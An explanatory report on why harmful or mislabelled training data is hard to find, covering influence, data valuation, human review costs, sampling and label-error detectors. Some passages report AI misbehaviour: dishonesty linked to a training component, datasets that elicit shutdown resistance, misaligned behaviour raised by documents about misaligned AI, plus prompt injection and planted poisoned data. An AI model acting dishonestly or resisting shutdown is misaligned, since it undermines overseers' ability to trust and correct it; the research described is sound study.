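# Why bad training data is hard to find: the cost of human review and the difficulty of predicting one example's effect

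## What makes a training point bad?

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs by fitting them to examples, called training data, instead of writing out rules. A program fitted to bad examples tends to inherit their defects. Some bad examples are wrong, some are irrelevant to the task, and attackers planted others. Statisticians have looked for troublesome data points since the 1970s, usually in small datasets. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) cites a 1980 paper by Cook and Weisberg that worked with 24 points and 10 parameters. Modern datasets contain millions of images or trillions of words, and the models fitted to them are too complicated for anyone to work out on paper how a single example affected them.

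### How a model learns from examples

A training point, or training example, is one item a model learns from. It is usually an input paired with the output the model should give for it. When the output is a category, the category's name is called the label. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) imagine 1,000 patients who each provide a medical history, which is the input, and a yes or no for whether they have been diagnosed with heart disease, which is the label. A learning algorithm uses these 1,000 pairs to produce a model that predicts the diagnosis from a new patient's history. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the output is whatever comes next, so the labels come from the document itself.

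The model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters, which textbooks write together as θ. To adjust them, the algorithm needs a score for how bad a guess was. That score is the loss. For a classifier, a usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded label: a probability of 90% costs 0.11, and a probability of 10% costs 2.30. Training looks for the θ that makes the average loss over all n training points small:

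(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

where zᵢ is the i-th training point and L its loss. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per parameter, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. The algorithm moves every parameter a little way against the gradient, takes another handful of training points, and repeats, often millions of times.

The loss compares the model's prediction with the recorded label, whether or not that label is correct. Training on a cat photograph labelled "dog" therefore pushes the parameters towards calling that cat a dog. The mislabelled photograph may even have a stronger effect than other examples, because a model that is already good at recognising cats gives "dog" a low probability, which makes the loss high.

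A deep network passes its input through many layers of arithmetic, each feeding the next. Large ones have billions of parameters. The effects of all the training points are mixed together in those parameters, and no part of the finished network corresponds to any one point.

Such a network can reach a low loss by memorising its training data, so a low training loss is weak evidence of how well it will do on new data. Developers therefore keep a validation set, a collection of trusted examples, out of training and use it to judge the model or the data. They choose what to measure on it, such as the share of correct answers, the average loss, or how often a chatbot lies.

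### Faulty points and harmful points

People use "bad" for two different properties of a training point. A faulty point is wrong in itself, for example mislabelled or garbled, whatever its effect on the model. A harmful point is one whose presence makes the trained model worse on a stated measure. If U(D) is the score of a model trained on dataset D, with higher scores better, then a point z is harmful when

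U(D without z) > U(D).

A training point can be faulty or harmful without being both. Faultiness is a property of the point itself, while harm also depends on the training algorithm and the rest of the training data.

A faulty training point can leave a prediction unchanged. For example, k-nearest neighbours, a very simple classifier, stores its training points and labels a new image by majority vote among the k stored images most like it. Suppose k is 5 and the five stored images most like a new photograph of a cat all show cats, but one is labelled "dog". The vote is four to one instead of five to nothing, so the photograph is still labelled "cat".

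Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, flipped 5% of the labels in their training sets and compared methods for finding the flipped labels. The methods that found the most often ranked labels that hardly mattered first, and reversing the first few did not change accuracy. Other methods lower a point's score only if it can change the result of a nearest-neighbor vote. These found fewer of the flipped labels, but reversing the labels they picked raised accuracy significantly, and some of those labels had not been flipped by the researchers. Since an expert usually has to check suspect labels, Zhang and colleagues conclude that "manually checking mislabeled but irrelevant points is clearly not desirable."

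Conversely, a correct point can do damage, which is easiest to see in language models. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) took models that had finished their main training and trained them further on 16,000 questions like "What is the capital of France?", with answers drawn from Wikipedia. The model could already answer half of the questions, but had never answered the other half correctly under any prompt they tried. On a separate set of questions, held out of training, that the model could answer beforehand, accuracy reached 93% early in the further training and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. When they trained only on facts the model already knew, accuracy stayed near 96%. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduces the effect on open-domain instruction data, which is closer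 to what developers use.

The cause seems to be interference between similar items in the model's memory. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the exercise with invented facts. When the facts were about made-up names that resembled real ones, the model forgot more of what it had known as the number of new facts grew. When the names were random strings of characters, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. A fact-checker reviewing the Wikipedia questions would have approved every accurate answer, including those that caused the forgetting.

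In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for behaviour. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, notably increased misaligned behaviour. Such documents can have this effect even if they contain no errors. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%.

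### Harmful to what, and in what company?

Because harm is defined relative to a measure, the same training data can be harmful on one measure and helpful on another. In the Wikipedia experiment, training on new facts made the model lose old knowledge but also raised its accuracy on the new facts to about 95%, so a developer who wanted the model to learn those facts would call them helpful.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, seems to have met the same trade-off in a commercial product. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was trained partly on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic left this component out of the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, after finding that it had contributed to misbehaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8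 reports that the model is markedly more honest when it acts on its own through software tools, but somewhat less resistant to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says the missing component likely explains the weaker resistance. This is a guess, since the two models differ in other ways, but if it is right, the same data made the model less honest and more resistant to prompt injection.

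Harm also depends on the model. Whether a fact is new depends on what the model has already learned, so a sentence that damages one language model may be harmless to another. The choice of which parameters to adjust matters too. When Kaplan and colleagues let training change only the attention layers, which relate words to one another, accuracy on the old facts finished at 93% instead of 78%, but the model learned almost none of the new facts. Koh and Liang trained two quite different image classifiers to tell dogs from fish, using 900 training images of each animal. They then estimated which training images had helped and which had hurt each classifier on one test picture of a fish. Dog pictures close to the test fish mostly hurt the classifier that compares raw pixels, while some of the most helpful images for the deep network were dogs.

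Whether a training point is bad also depends on the rest of the data. Koh and Liang also trained a model on the records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be back in hospital within 30 days. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and 3 of those had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, which left 4 children, 3 of whom had. The model then misjudged many of the children in the test data. For one such mistake, each of the 4 remaining children's records had an estimated influence 30 to 40 times that of the next most influential patient, and 3 of them pushed the model towards the error. The fault came from deleting the other 20 records. Nobody had altered those 3, so a reviewer comparing them with the hospital's files would have found nothing to correct.

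Duplicates can also hide a training point's effect. In a small two-dimensional example, Zhang and colleagues found only three training points whose individual removal changed the predictions they were checking. After they duplicated every point, no single removal changed those predictions. By the definition above, two copies of a damaging record can each count as harmless, because removing one leaves the other in place.

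### Two obstacles

A reviewer can tell whether an example is faulty by looking at it, at least where there is a definite answer to check against, such as whether a photograph shows a cat. But Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, observe that datasets have grown too large for people to curate, and that much of the material is scraped from the web and labelled by rules of thumb or by non-experts on tight budgets. Koh and Liang note that even when an expert would recognise a wrong label at a glance, in many applications nobody can check every label. Web text is also harder to judge, because it often has no correct answer. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), "high-quality" has no clear definition for the data used in a language model's main training.

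Even in a small dataset, someone reading a training point can only guess whether it is harmful, because harm depends on how the model would have turned out without that point. The direct way to check is to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to do for every point in a large dataset.

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), 21 machine-learning researchers were not very good at guessing how training data would change a model's behaviour. They looked at samples from sets of about 150 training examples and chose, from a list of eight, a behaviour that each set would bring out. They saw ten examples from a set by default and opened more in only 35% of trials. They were right 63% of the time, while random guesses would have been right half the time because many sets brought out several of the behaviours. A leading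 language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 86% of the time, although much of that came from answering "resists shutdown", which was correct for 67% of the sets. Anyone who gave that answer every time would have done slightly better than the researchers. The test was hard because the data was built to have side effects that a reader would not expect, and the median participant spent under three minutes on each set.

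Ordinary web pages give a similar result. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on choosing training text for language models, collected human quality judgements on 499 documents and compared them with several automatic filters. The filter that best matched the human judgements ranked a document people rated good above one they rated poor about 82% of the time. A model trained on the text it selected scored about 28.5% on a set of standard language tests. Several filters that matched the human judgements less well, about 73% of the time, produced models that scored above 31%. So documents that people rate highly do not reliably make a better model, and it is not clear that paying for more careful reading would help.

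### Data values

A data value is a score for how much a training point contributes to a model or how well it fits trusted data. *OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes every method of this kind as assigning one score to each point in the dataset. Ghorbani and Zou's original motive was partly to find a fair way to pay people, such as patients, whose records go into a model. Data values can also help with both obstacles to finding bad data. Reviewers who cannot read a million items can sort them by value and read the lowest thousand. They also don't have to infer harm from how an item looks, because the value comes from a calculation about the model. When Ghorbani and Zou checked three datasets containing wrong labels, starting with the lowest-valued points, they found the wrong labels early.

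Ghorbani and Zou stress that a value of this sort depends, and should depend, on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the other training data. If the task changes from predicting who gets heart disease to predicting the age at which it starts, a patient's record may become more or less valuable.

A low value can also mean different things depending on the method used to compute it. Jiang and colleagues compared eleven methods on several tasks and found that none was best on all of them. Data-OOB, which checks a point's label against the predictions of models that did not train on that point, was the most accurate at spotting flipped labels. In a separate test, the researchers removed points in order of value and tracked the model's accuracy. Data-OOB did no better than random numbers in that test, so its scores were little help in identifying which points the model depended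 on.

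## What would it cost for people to check the data?

The most direct way to find faulty training examples is to pay people to look at every one. Checking all the text that a large language model learns from would take hundreds of thousands of working years. Smaller collections, such as examples of good and bad chatbot answers, are more manageable, and developers pay people to check parts of them.

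### Reading everything once

In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4, a pair of language models. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the training data contained more than 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, long documents and other text. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model handles as one unit.

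Turning tokens into reading time takes two more numbers. The first is the length of a token. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, measured 4.70 bytes of English web text per token for an earlier DeepSeek model. A letter takes up one byte, and an average English word plus the space after it takes up about six, so a token is a little over three quarters of a word. The second number is reading speed. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute and fiction at 260. With round figures of 0.75 words per token and 240 words per minute:

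32 trillion tokens × 0.75 = 24 trillion words

24 trillion words ÷ 240 = 100 billion minutes, or about 1.7 billion hours

A full-time job is about 2,000 hours a year, so reading the dataset once would take about 830,000 working years. At $15 an hour, it would cost $25 billion. Other recent datasets are smaller but still far too large to read. Sirovatka and colleagues trained their largest model on 17 trillion tokens, which would cost about $13 billion to read at the same reading speed and wage.

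The cost depends heavily on the wage. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) cites figures from a news article in which pay for labelling data ranged from about $1 to $50 an hour in 2023. At those wages, reading DeepSeek's data once would cost between $1.7 billion and $83 billion. Finishing within a year would take 830,000 full-time readers at any wage.

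The estimate of 1.7 billion hours is probably too low. Brysbaert's reading speeds are for ordinary English prose, and code and mathematics take longer to read and much longer to check. DeepSeek's data is in many languages, and the company prioritized scientific papers and technical reports. Only experts could judge those, and few would do it for $15 an hour. The estimate also doesn't include time to look up facts or record decisions. On the other hand, large web datasets usually contain repeated passages, and reviewers could skip the copies.

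Kandpal and Raffel estimated a related cost, that of paying people to write such datasets from scratch. To keep the estimate low, they assumed that writers produce 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. For 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, they estimated that writing the data would typically cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. By the same method, writing the 40 million words of the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost $85,560, while its 15th edition cost $32 million before printing.

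People read about eight times faster than these imagined writers type, so at the same wage, reading costs about an eighth as much as writing. Dividing Kandpal and Raffel's ratios by eight suggests that reading the data once, even at $3.85 an hour, would usually cost at least as much as the whole training run and sometimes more than 100 times as much. Few developers would pay that much to have their data read once.

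DeepSeek uses automatic filters to remove machine-generated and templated pages. In the model card for DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek (2026) says that it screens out as much personal information as possible, but that some may remain because there is so much data.

### The price of one judgement

People can more realistically check the smaller datasets that developers use later in training. One common type consists of preference pairs, each containing two answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. Developers use the pairs to train a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers so that further training can favour the good ones. A pair is faulty if the worse answer is marked instead.

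For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after checking. Their human team had fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers. Each pair took an annotator 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. The team completed 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 pairs. Liu and colleagues give no exact total, but they report that people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs and software handled the rest.

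At those prices, having people check all 40 million pairs would cost between $4 million and $28 million. A large company could afford this, but the same team would need about 300 years, so the company would have to hire and train thousands of annotators.

Cheap judgements may also do little to improve a model. Liu and colleagues started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of standard tests, then added data that people had checked in one of three ways. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose to 71.4. When they also had notes on what a good answer should contain, it rose to 72.1. It reached 74.2 under the full procedure, which also required annotators to look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. Each method used a different subset of the data, and this alone could account for differences of up to 0.6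 points, so the 0.4-point gain from the simplest kind of checking may be due to chance.

### Why one reviewer is not enough

Reviewers make mistakes too. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of labelling with a reference set that people had verified under the full procedure. People working without language-model tools agreed with the reference on 81% of the pairs where one answer was objectively better, and on 76% of the pairs where the choice was a matter of taste. If the reference is right, one such person would mislabel about one pair in five.

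The usual remedy is to ask several people and take the majority answer. Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, work out how many people to ask. Suppose that each of n reviewers answers a yes-or-no question, that n is odd, and that each is wrong with probability φ, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when more than half of them are wrong, which has the probability

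Σ C(n, k) φᵏ (1 − φ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k reviewers are wrong. The table gives the result for an easy, a middling and a hard question.

| Reviewers per item | Each wrong 10% of the time | Each wrong 20% of the time | Each wrong 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 10.4% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 32% |
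| 7 | 0.3% | 3.3% | 29% |

If each reviewer is wrong 20% of the time, it takes 13 of them for the majority to be wrong less than 1% of the time. On hard questions, extra reviewers barely help, and if each is wrong more than half the time, adding reviewers makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Having people read DeepSeek's training data five times would cost $125 billion.

Real reviewers also tend to make the same mistakes as each other, so the table is optimistic. Liao and colleagues studied two image datasets, with about 196,000 and 16,000 labelling tasks, in which a professional company had given each task to several workers. Workers answered questions such as whether an object in a picture was a pedestrian. They disagreed with the majority mainly because the image was ambiguous, they were less skilled than others, or they had grown tired during a shift. An ambiguous image can mislead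 most reviewers, and then adding more reviewers doesn't fix the majority's answer.

Liao and colleagues built a model to reduce the repeated work. It predicts which planned answers would end up in the minority, so that they can be cancelled before anyone does them. In simulations on the recorded answers, this removed over 35% of the repeats and kept more than 99.9% of the majority labels unchanged. The method does not correct any majority labels that are wrong. Even if the same saving were possible for text, five readings of DeepSeek's data would cost about $80 billion.

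On a fixed budget, labelling one example a second time means leaving another unlabelled. Forhad and Shi (2026), in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, tested this trade-off in active learning, where the model picks the examples it would learn most from and people label only those. This worked better than labelling random examples when the labels were correct, but worse when annotators made errors at a moderate rate, because the chosen examples affect the model strongly and a wrong label on one of them does more damage. Forhad and Shi then set aside 20% of the same budget for the annotator to relabel some examples. Accuracy improved even when they chose those examples at random, and improved more when they chose the ones that looked wrong.

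The mathematical argument for asking the same annotator again assumes that mistakes are independent. That is plausible for slips of attention, but an annotator who has misunderstood a category will probably give the same wrong answer twice, so it would be better to ask someone else.

### What a sample can find

Reviewers can also read a random sample. If a share p of the items is bad, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad item, a reviewer needs this to be 0.05 or less. Taking logarithms gives

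n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. If one item in 100 is bad, about 300 are enough. The rule also works in reverse: a reviewer who reads 300 random items and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are bad.

The next table applies the rule to documents of 1,000 tokens. Each takes a little over three minutes to read, which costs 78 cents at $15 an hour.

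| Share of documents that are bad | Documents to read | Reading time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 16 hours | $230 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,560 hours | $23,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 78 working years | $2.3 million |

The sample needed to estimate how common a fault is doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so sampling is an inexpensive way to check for common faults. Liu and colleagues used sampling to check the notes that language models had written about the preference pairs in their dataset. In a random sample of 500, people agreed with 96% of the models' decisions about what kind of task a pair involved, but only 87% of those about whether it had an objectively better answer. With a sample of that size, the margin of error on the second figure is about three percentage points.

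Rare faults are expensive to find. DeepSeek's training data would make 32 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. If an attacker had planted 250 bad documents among them, reviewers would have to read about 380 million documents, at a cost of roughly $300 million, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. This assumes that they recognise every bad document they read. Reviewers who overlook one in five would have to read 25% more, and reading more would not help reviewers who cannot tell that the documents are bad.

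Sampling is also of limited use for cleaning data. A sample might show that 2% of a dataset's one million labels are wrong, but not which 20,000. The reviewer can correct the wrong labels in the sample but would have to check the rest of the dataset to find the others.

### Language models as reviewers

Language models can read much more than people can. Liu and colleagues say that a model often costs between a tenth and a hundredth as much as a person to label a preference pair. In an example budget, they assume $0.50 for a person's judgement, $0.05 for a model that sees similar pairs labelled by people, and $0.01 for a mostly automatic check.

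Companies usually charge for language models by the token. Each dollar charged per million tokens adds $32 million to the cost of reading DeepSeek's data once, so a model priced at $5 per million tokens could read it all for $160 million, before any charge for its answers. That is less than 1% of the cost of human readers, who at $15 an hour cost about $780 per million tokens. Even so, $160 million is a lot to spend on checking, which helps explain why developers do most of their filtering with much smaller programs, like those compared in *DataComp-LM*.

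Working alone, the models that Liu and colleagues used were less accurate than people. They agreed with the reference labels on 75% of the objective pairs and 63% of the subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for people without language models. Combining the two worked best. Models that saw similar examples already labelled by people, in a process that also included human checking, agreed on 93% and 84%. However, people with access to language models had produced the reference labels, which may have favoured the combined method. Most of the models dated from 2024 and 2025, and today's are considerably stronger, so their error rates are probably lower.

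The same difference appeared in the reward models. Filtering new data with language models alone raised the average test score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human checking raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Giving the language models a modest number of human-labelled examples made their large number of automatic judgements more useful, raising the score by 0.9 points over filtering with language models alone.

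False alarms become a problem when faults are rare. Liu and colleagues had a language model search all 40 million pairs for personal information, and it flagged about 28,000. It gave about 23,000 of these one of its two lowest sensitivity scores, and people who checked a random sample of that group found no real personal information. A second model classed more than 93% of the remaining 4,700 or so as indirect details such as ages or invented usernames.

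This would happen even with a much better model. Suppose one document in 10,000 is faulty, and a model catches 90% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. Out of a million documents, it would flag 90 faulty ones and about 10,000 good ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. Across 32 billion documents, people would have to read about 320 million flagged documents, which would take 8,400 working years and cost $250 million.

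One way to reduce the cost is to have people check only the most doubtful labels. In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one model labeled each item, another estimated the probability that the label was wrong, and people reviewed the labels most likely to be wrong, up to a fixed budget. On six datasets of images, short texts and questions about medical pictures, this saved up to 90% of the cost of human labeling. On most of the datasets, models trained on the resulting labels performed within 2% of models trained on fully human labels. Using a different model to find errors usually worked better than having a model check its own labels, perhaps because a model tends to miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

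Other researchers use no human reviewers. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (*Hide and Seek in Noise Labels*, 2025) used two small models to pick out suspicious labels and a large language model to replace them. In some of their tests, the final classifier did nearly as well as one trained on correct labels. They point out that even GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, could not label every item correctly, so they used a training method that tolerates some remaining errors.

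Both experiments used classification tasks with a fixed list of possible answers, which are easier to check than web text. If a 90% saving were possible for DeepSeek's data, human review would still cost $2.5 billion and take 83,000 working years. A more ordinary budget of $1 million would pay for one reading each of about 1.3 million documents of 1,000 tokens, or one in every 25,000. How much bad data the readers find depends almost entirely on how the documents are chosen.

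## Can a model's own errors tell reviewers where to look?

Reviewers can start with the items where a trained model's prediction differs from the label. If most labels in a set of cat and dog photographs are right, a model trained on that set learns what typical cats and dogs look like. When it then classifies a photograph labelled "dog" as a cat, the label may be wrong and is worth checking.

A model's errors don't reveal wrong labels that it has memorised. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained image classifiers on datasets in which between 8% and 58% of the labels were wrong. After two passes through the data, the share of images on which model and label disagreed was within three percentage points of the true share of errors. After 40 passes it was below 2% on every dataset, because the models had learned the wrong labels too.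 A detector that relies on a model's predictions therefore has to use either a model that never trained on the item being checked or predictions made before the model memorises the labels.

### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) predicts each item's class using a model that was not trained on that item. The method splits the dataset into parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses it to predict the part left out. Repeating this for each part gives every item a probability for each class.

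Next, each class gets a threshold equal to the average probability that the models give that class on items labelled with it. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for cats and 0.6 for dogs. A photograph labelled "cat" that gets 0.35 for cat and 0.65 for dog passes only the dog threshold, so the method counts it as a likely dog. A photograph labelled "dog" that gets 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog passes neither threshold, so the method leaves it out of the count, although a plain comparison of prediction and label would flag it. Separate thresholds help because models are often more confident about some classes than others. If an item passes several thresholds, the method chooses the class with the highest probability.

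The counts go into a table of given labels against likely true labels. Here is an invented one for 1,000 photographs with each label:

| | Likely cat | Likely dog |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "cat" | 760, scaled to 950 | 40, scaled to 50 |
| Labelled "dog" | 18, scaled to 30 | 582, scaled to 970 |

Only 800 of the photographs labelled "cat" passed a threshold, so the method scales the counts in that row up to a total of 1,000. It does the same for the photographs labelled "dog". The estimate is 50 + 30 = 80 wrong labels out of 2,000, or 4%.

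One common version ranks the items by margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class. The cat photograph above has a margin of 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30. Reviewers receive the 80 items with the lowest margins.

The mathematics assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Under this assumption, a leopard is more likely to be labelled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but every photograph of a leopard is equally likely to be mislabelled. In practice, annotators make more mistakes on blurred or unusual pictures.

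### The area under the margin

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, watch the model while it learns. A network gives each class a raw score, z, before converting the scores into probabilities. In pass t through the data, the margin of an item x with label y is

Mₜ(x, y) = z(y) − the highest z of any other class,

and the area under the margin is the average of Mₜ over all the passes.

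If a picture of a bird is labelled "dog", training on it raises its dog score, while training on correctly labelled birds raises its bird score. The second effect is stronger for most of the training, so the picture's margin is negative. For a correctly labelled dog, training on the other dogs also raises its dog score, so its margin soon becomes positive.

The method also needs a cut-off, which Pleiss and colleagues set using decoys. In a dataset with 100 classes, they move about 1% of the items to an invented 101st class. These labels are certainly wrong, and the network can learn them only by memorising. The cut-off is the average margin that only the top 1% of decoys exceed, and any non-decoy item at or below it counts as mislabelled. They stop training about halfway, before the network has memorised much, then repeat the process with different decoys so that they can check the first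 set too. Together the two half-runs take about as much computation as training one network normally. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, removing the 13% of images that the method flagged cut the error rate by 1.2 percentage points.

### What people found when they checked the flags

The best-known use of confident learning is in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021). They mostly examined test sets, the data researchers use to grade finished models, but they used all the data from three collections that had no separate test set. Five crowd workers looked at each flagged item they checked, and the given label counted as an error if fewer than three of the workers agreed with it.

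| Dataset | Items | Flagged | Checked | Confirmed errors | Share of checked flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10,000 | 275 | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 10,000 | 2,235 | 2,235 | 585 | 26% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 29,780 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 458 | 19% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
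| QuickDraw (sketches) | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 7,532 | 93 | 93 | 82 | 88% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 1,310 | 725 | 55% |
| Amazon Reviews | 10.0 million | 533,249 | 1,000 | 732 | 73% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 20,371 | 307 | 307 | 275 | 90% |

On average across the datasets, workers confirmed 51% of the flags. For ImageNet, getting five opinions on all 50,000 images would have taken 250,000 judgements. Checking only the flagged images took 27,200, which is 89% fewer and saved about $22,000 at 10 cents a judgement. Each confirmed error took roughly nine judgements. QuickDraw had too many flags to check them all, since five opinions on each would have taken 34 million judgements. Workers saw only 2,500 sketches, from which Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller extrapolated a figure of 5.1 million errors.

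The method saved work on ImageNet but missed most of the errors. Experts later reviewed 1,934 of the images, some flagged and some not, taking 67 seconds on each compared with the crowd workers' 5. They found wrong labels on 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since the method had left about 44,600 images unflagged, it must have missed around 7,000 errors and caught fewer than a third of the total. More than half of the errors among the unflagged images were in pictures of two things, either of which could have been the label. The flags were better at finding simple mistakes, where the model's suggestion was right and the given label was wrong. These made up 18% of the flagged images and 3% of the others.

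### When bad points are rare

Language models that review documents raise mostly false alarms when faults are rare, and the same is true of any detector. If a share p of the items is bad, and a detector flags a share r of the bad items and a share f of the good ones, then

share of flags that are correct = rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p)).

A detector that catches 99% of bad points and wrongly flags 1% of good ones would be better than anything in the table above. But if one point in 10,000 is bad, only about 1 in 100 of its flags would be correct. Catching only 90% of bad points, with the same rate of wrong flags, would barely lower that share, because nearly all the flags fall on good points either way. If one point in 100 is bad, half the flags would be correct, and if one in ten is bad, 92% would be.

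Such a detector is still useful. If 100 of a million items were bad, reviewers would read about 10,100 items and miss only one bad one. But with bad items this rare, half the flags would be correct only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about one good item in 10,000.

Real detectors are far from that. Li, Fan and colleagues ran confident learning on CIFAR-100 with its original labels, which they treated as correct, and it flagged 4.6% of the images. At that rate, only about one flag in 460 would be correct, even if the detector never missed a bad point. The true false-alarm rate is probably lower, because some of CIFAR-100's original labels are wrong. Pleiss and colleagues saw the same difficulty with errors they injected themselves, as all the methods they compared struggled most on datasets with many classes and few wrong labels.

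### Rare, hard or wrong?

Many false alarms are good but unusual examples. A model gives a label a low probability when few similar items carry it, as with a cat labelled "dog" but also a correctly labelled dog of an uncommon breed. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller show correctly labelled images that confident learning flagged, including an aeroplane photographed from inside its cockpit and a close-up of part of an old sewing machine.

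Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, tracked a model's uncertainty about two pictures of moles during training. One was wrongly labelled "melanoma" and the other was correctly labelled but hard to recognise, yet their uncertainty curves were nearly identical. Recording whether the prediction matched the label at each stage helped to distinguish such cases. When the label was wrong, the mismatch usually lasted, but when the label was correct and the example was hard, the model tended to start predicting the label as training went on. A very rare example may have too few similar examples for this to happen before the model memorises it.

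How quickly a model forgets an example is another clue to whether the example is mislabelled. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) considers a model that first learns one half of a dataset perfectly and then trains only on the other half. For a simplified linear model, it proves that the model eventually forgets both the mislabelled and the rare examples from the first half, but forgets the mislabelled ones much faster. Since only the speed differs, a developer would still have to choose a cut-off.

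The confusion does most damage to small groups. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, made a toy dataset with 90% of the points in one class and 10% in the other, and mislabelled five points in each class. A standard detector ranked ten points from the small class as the most suspicious. They then calibrated the model, adjusting its probabilities so that, for example, predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. After that, the detector flagged points in both classes. Calibration also improved several detectors, including the area under the margin, on 19 more realistic datasets. Calibration requires keeping some labelled examples out of training.

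A developer who deletes flagged items without looking at them could therefore remove much of a small group, causing the same kind of damage as when Koh and Liang deleted most of the children's records from their hospital data.

### Tests on real errors

Researchers often test detectors by changing labels at random, which produces errors that are easy to spot. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) also used real mistakes made by people and websites. Each method picked as many items as there were wrong labels, and was scored on the share of wrong labels it missed. The ranges for confident learning cover four versions of the method.

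| Dataset | Labels that are wrong | Missed by random checking | Missed by area under the margin | Missed by confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random errors added | 20% | 80% | 7% | 9–24% |
| CIFAR-10N, combined human labels | 9% | 91% | 24% | 30–52% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst human labels | 40% | 60% | 13% | 17–28% |
| Clothing1M (clothes) | 38% | 62% | 29% | 33–42% |
| Food-101N (food) | 19% | 81% | 38% | 44–66% |

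Both methods were much better than chance, but they missed more of the real errors than of the random ones. One reason is that people confuse things that look alike. Li, Fan and colleagues found that about a third of the human errors on CIFAR-100 named a class closely related to the true one. Their detector uses a finished model to compare the pattern of each item's gradient with the typical pattern for each class. It found 54% of the errors between unrelated classes but only 28% of those between related ones.

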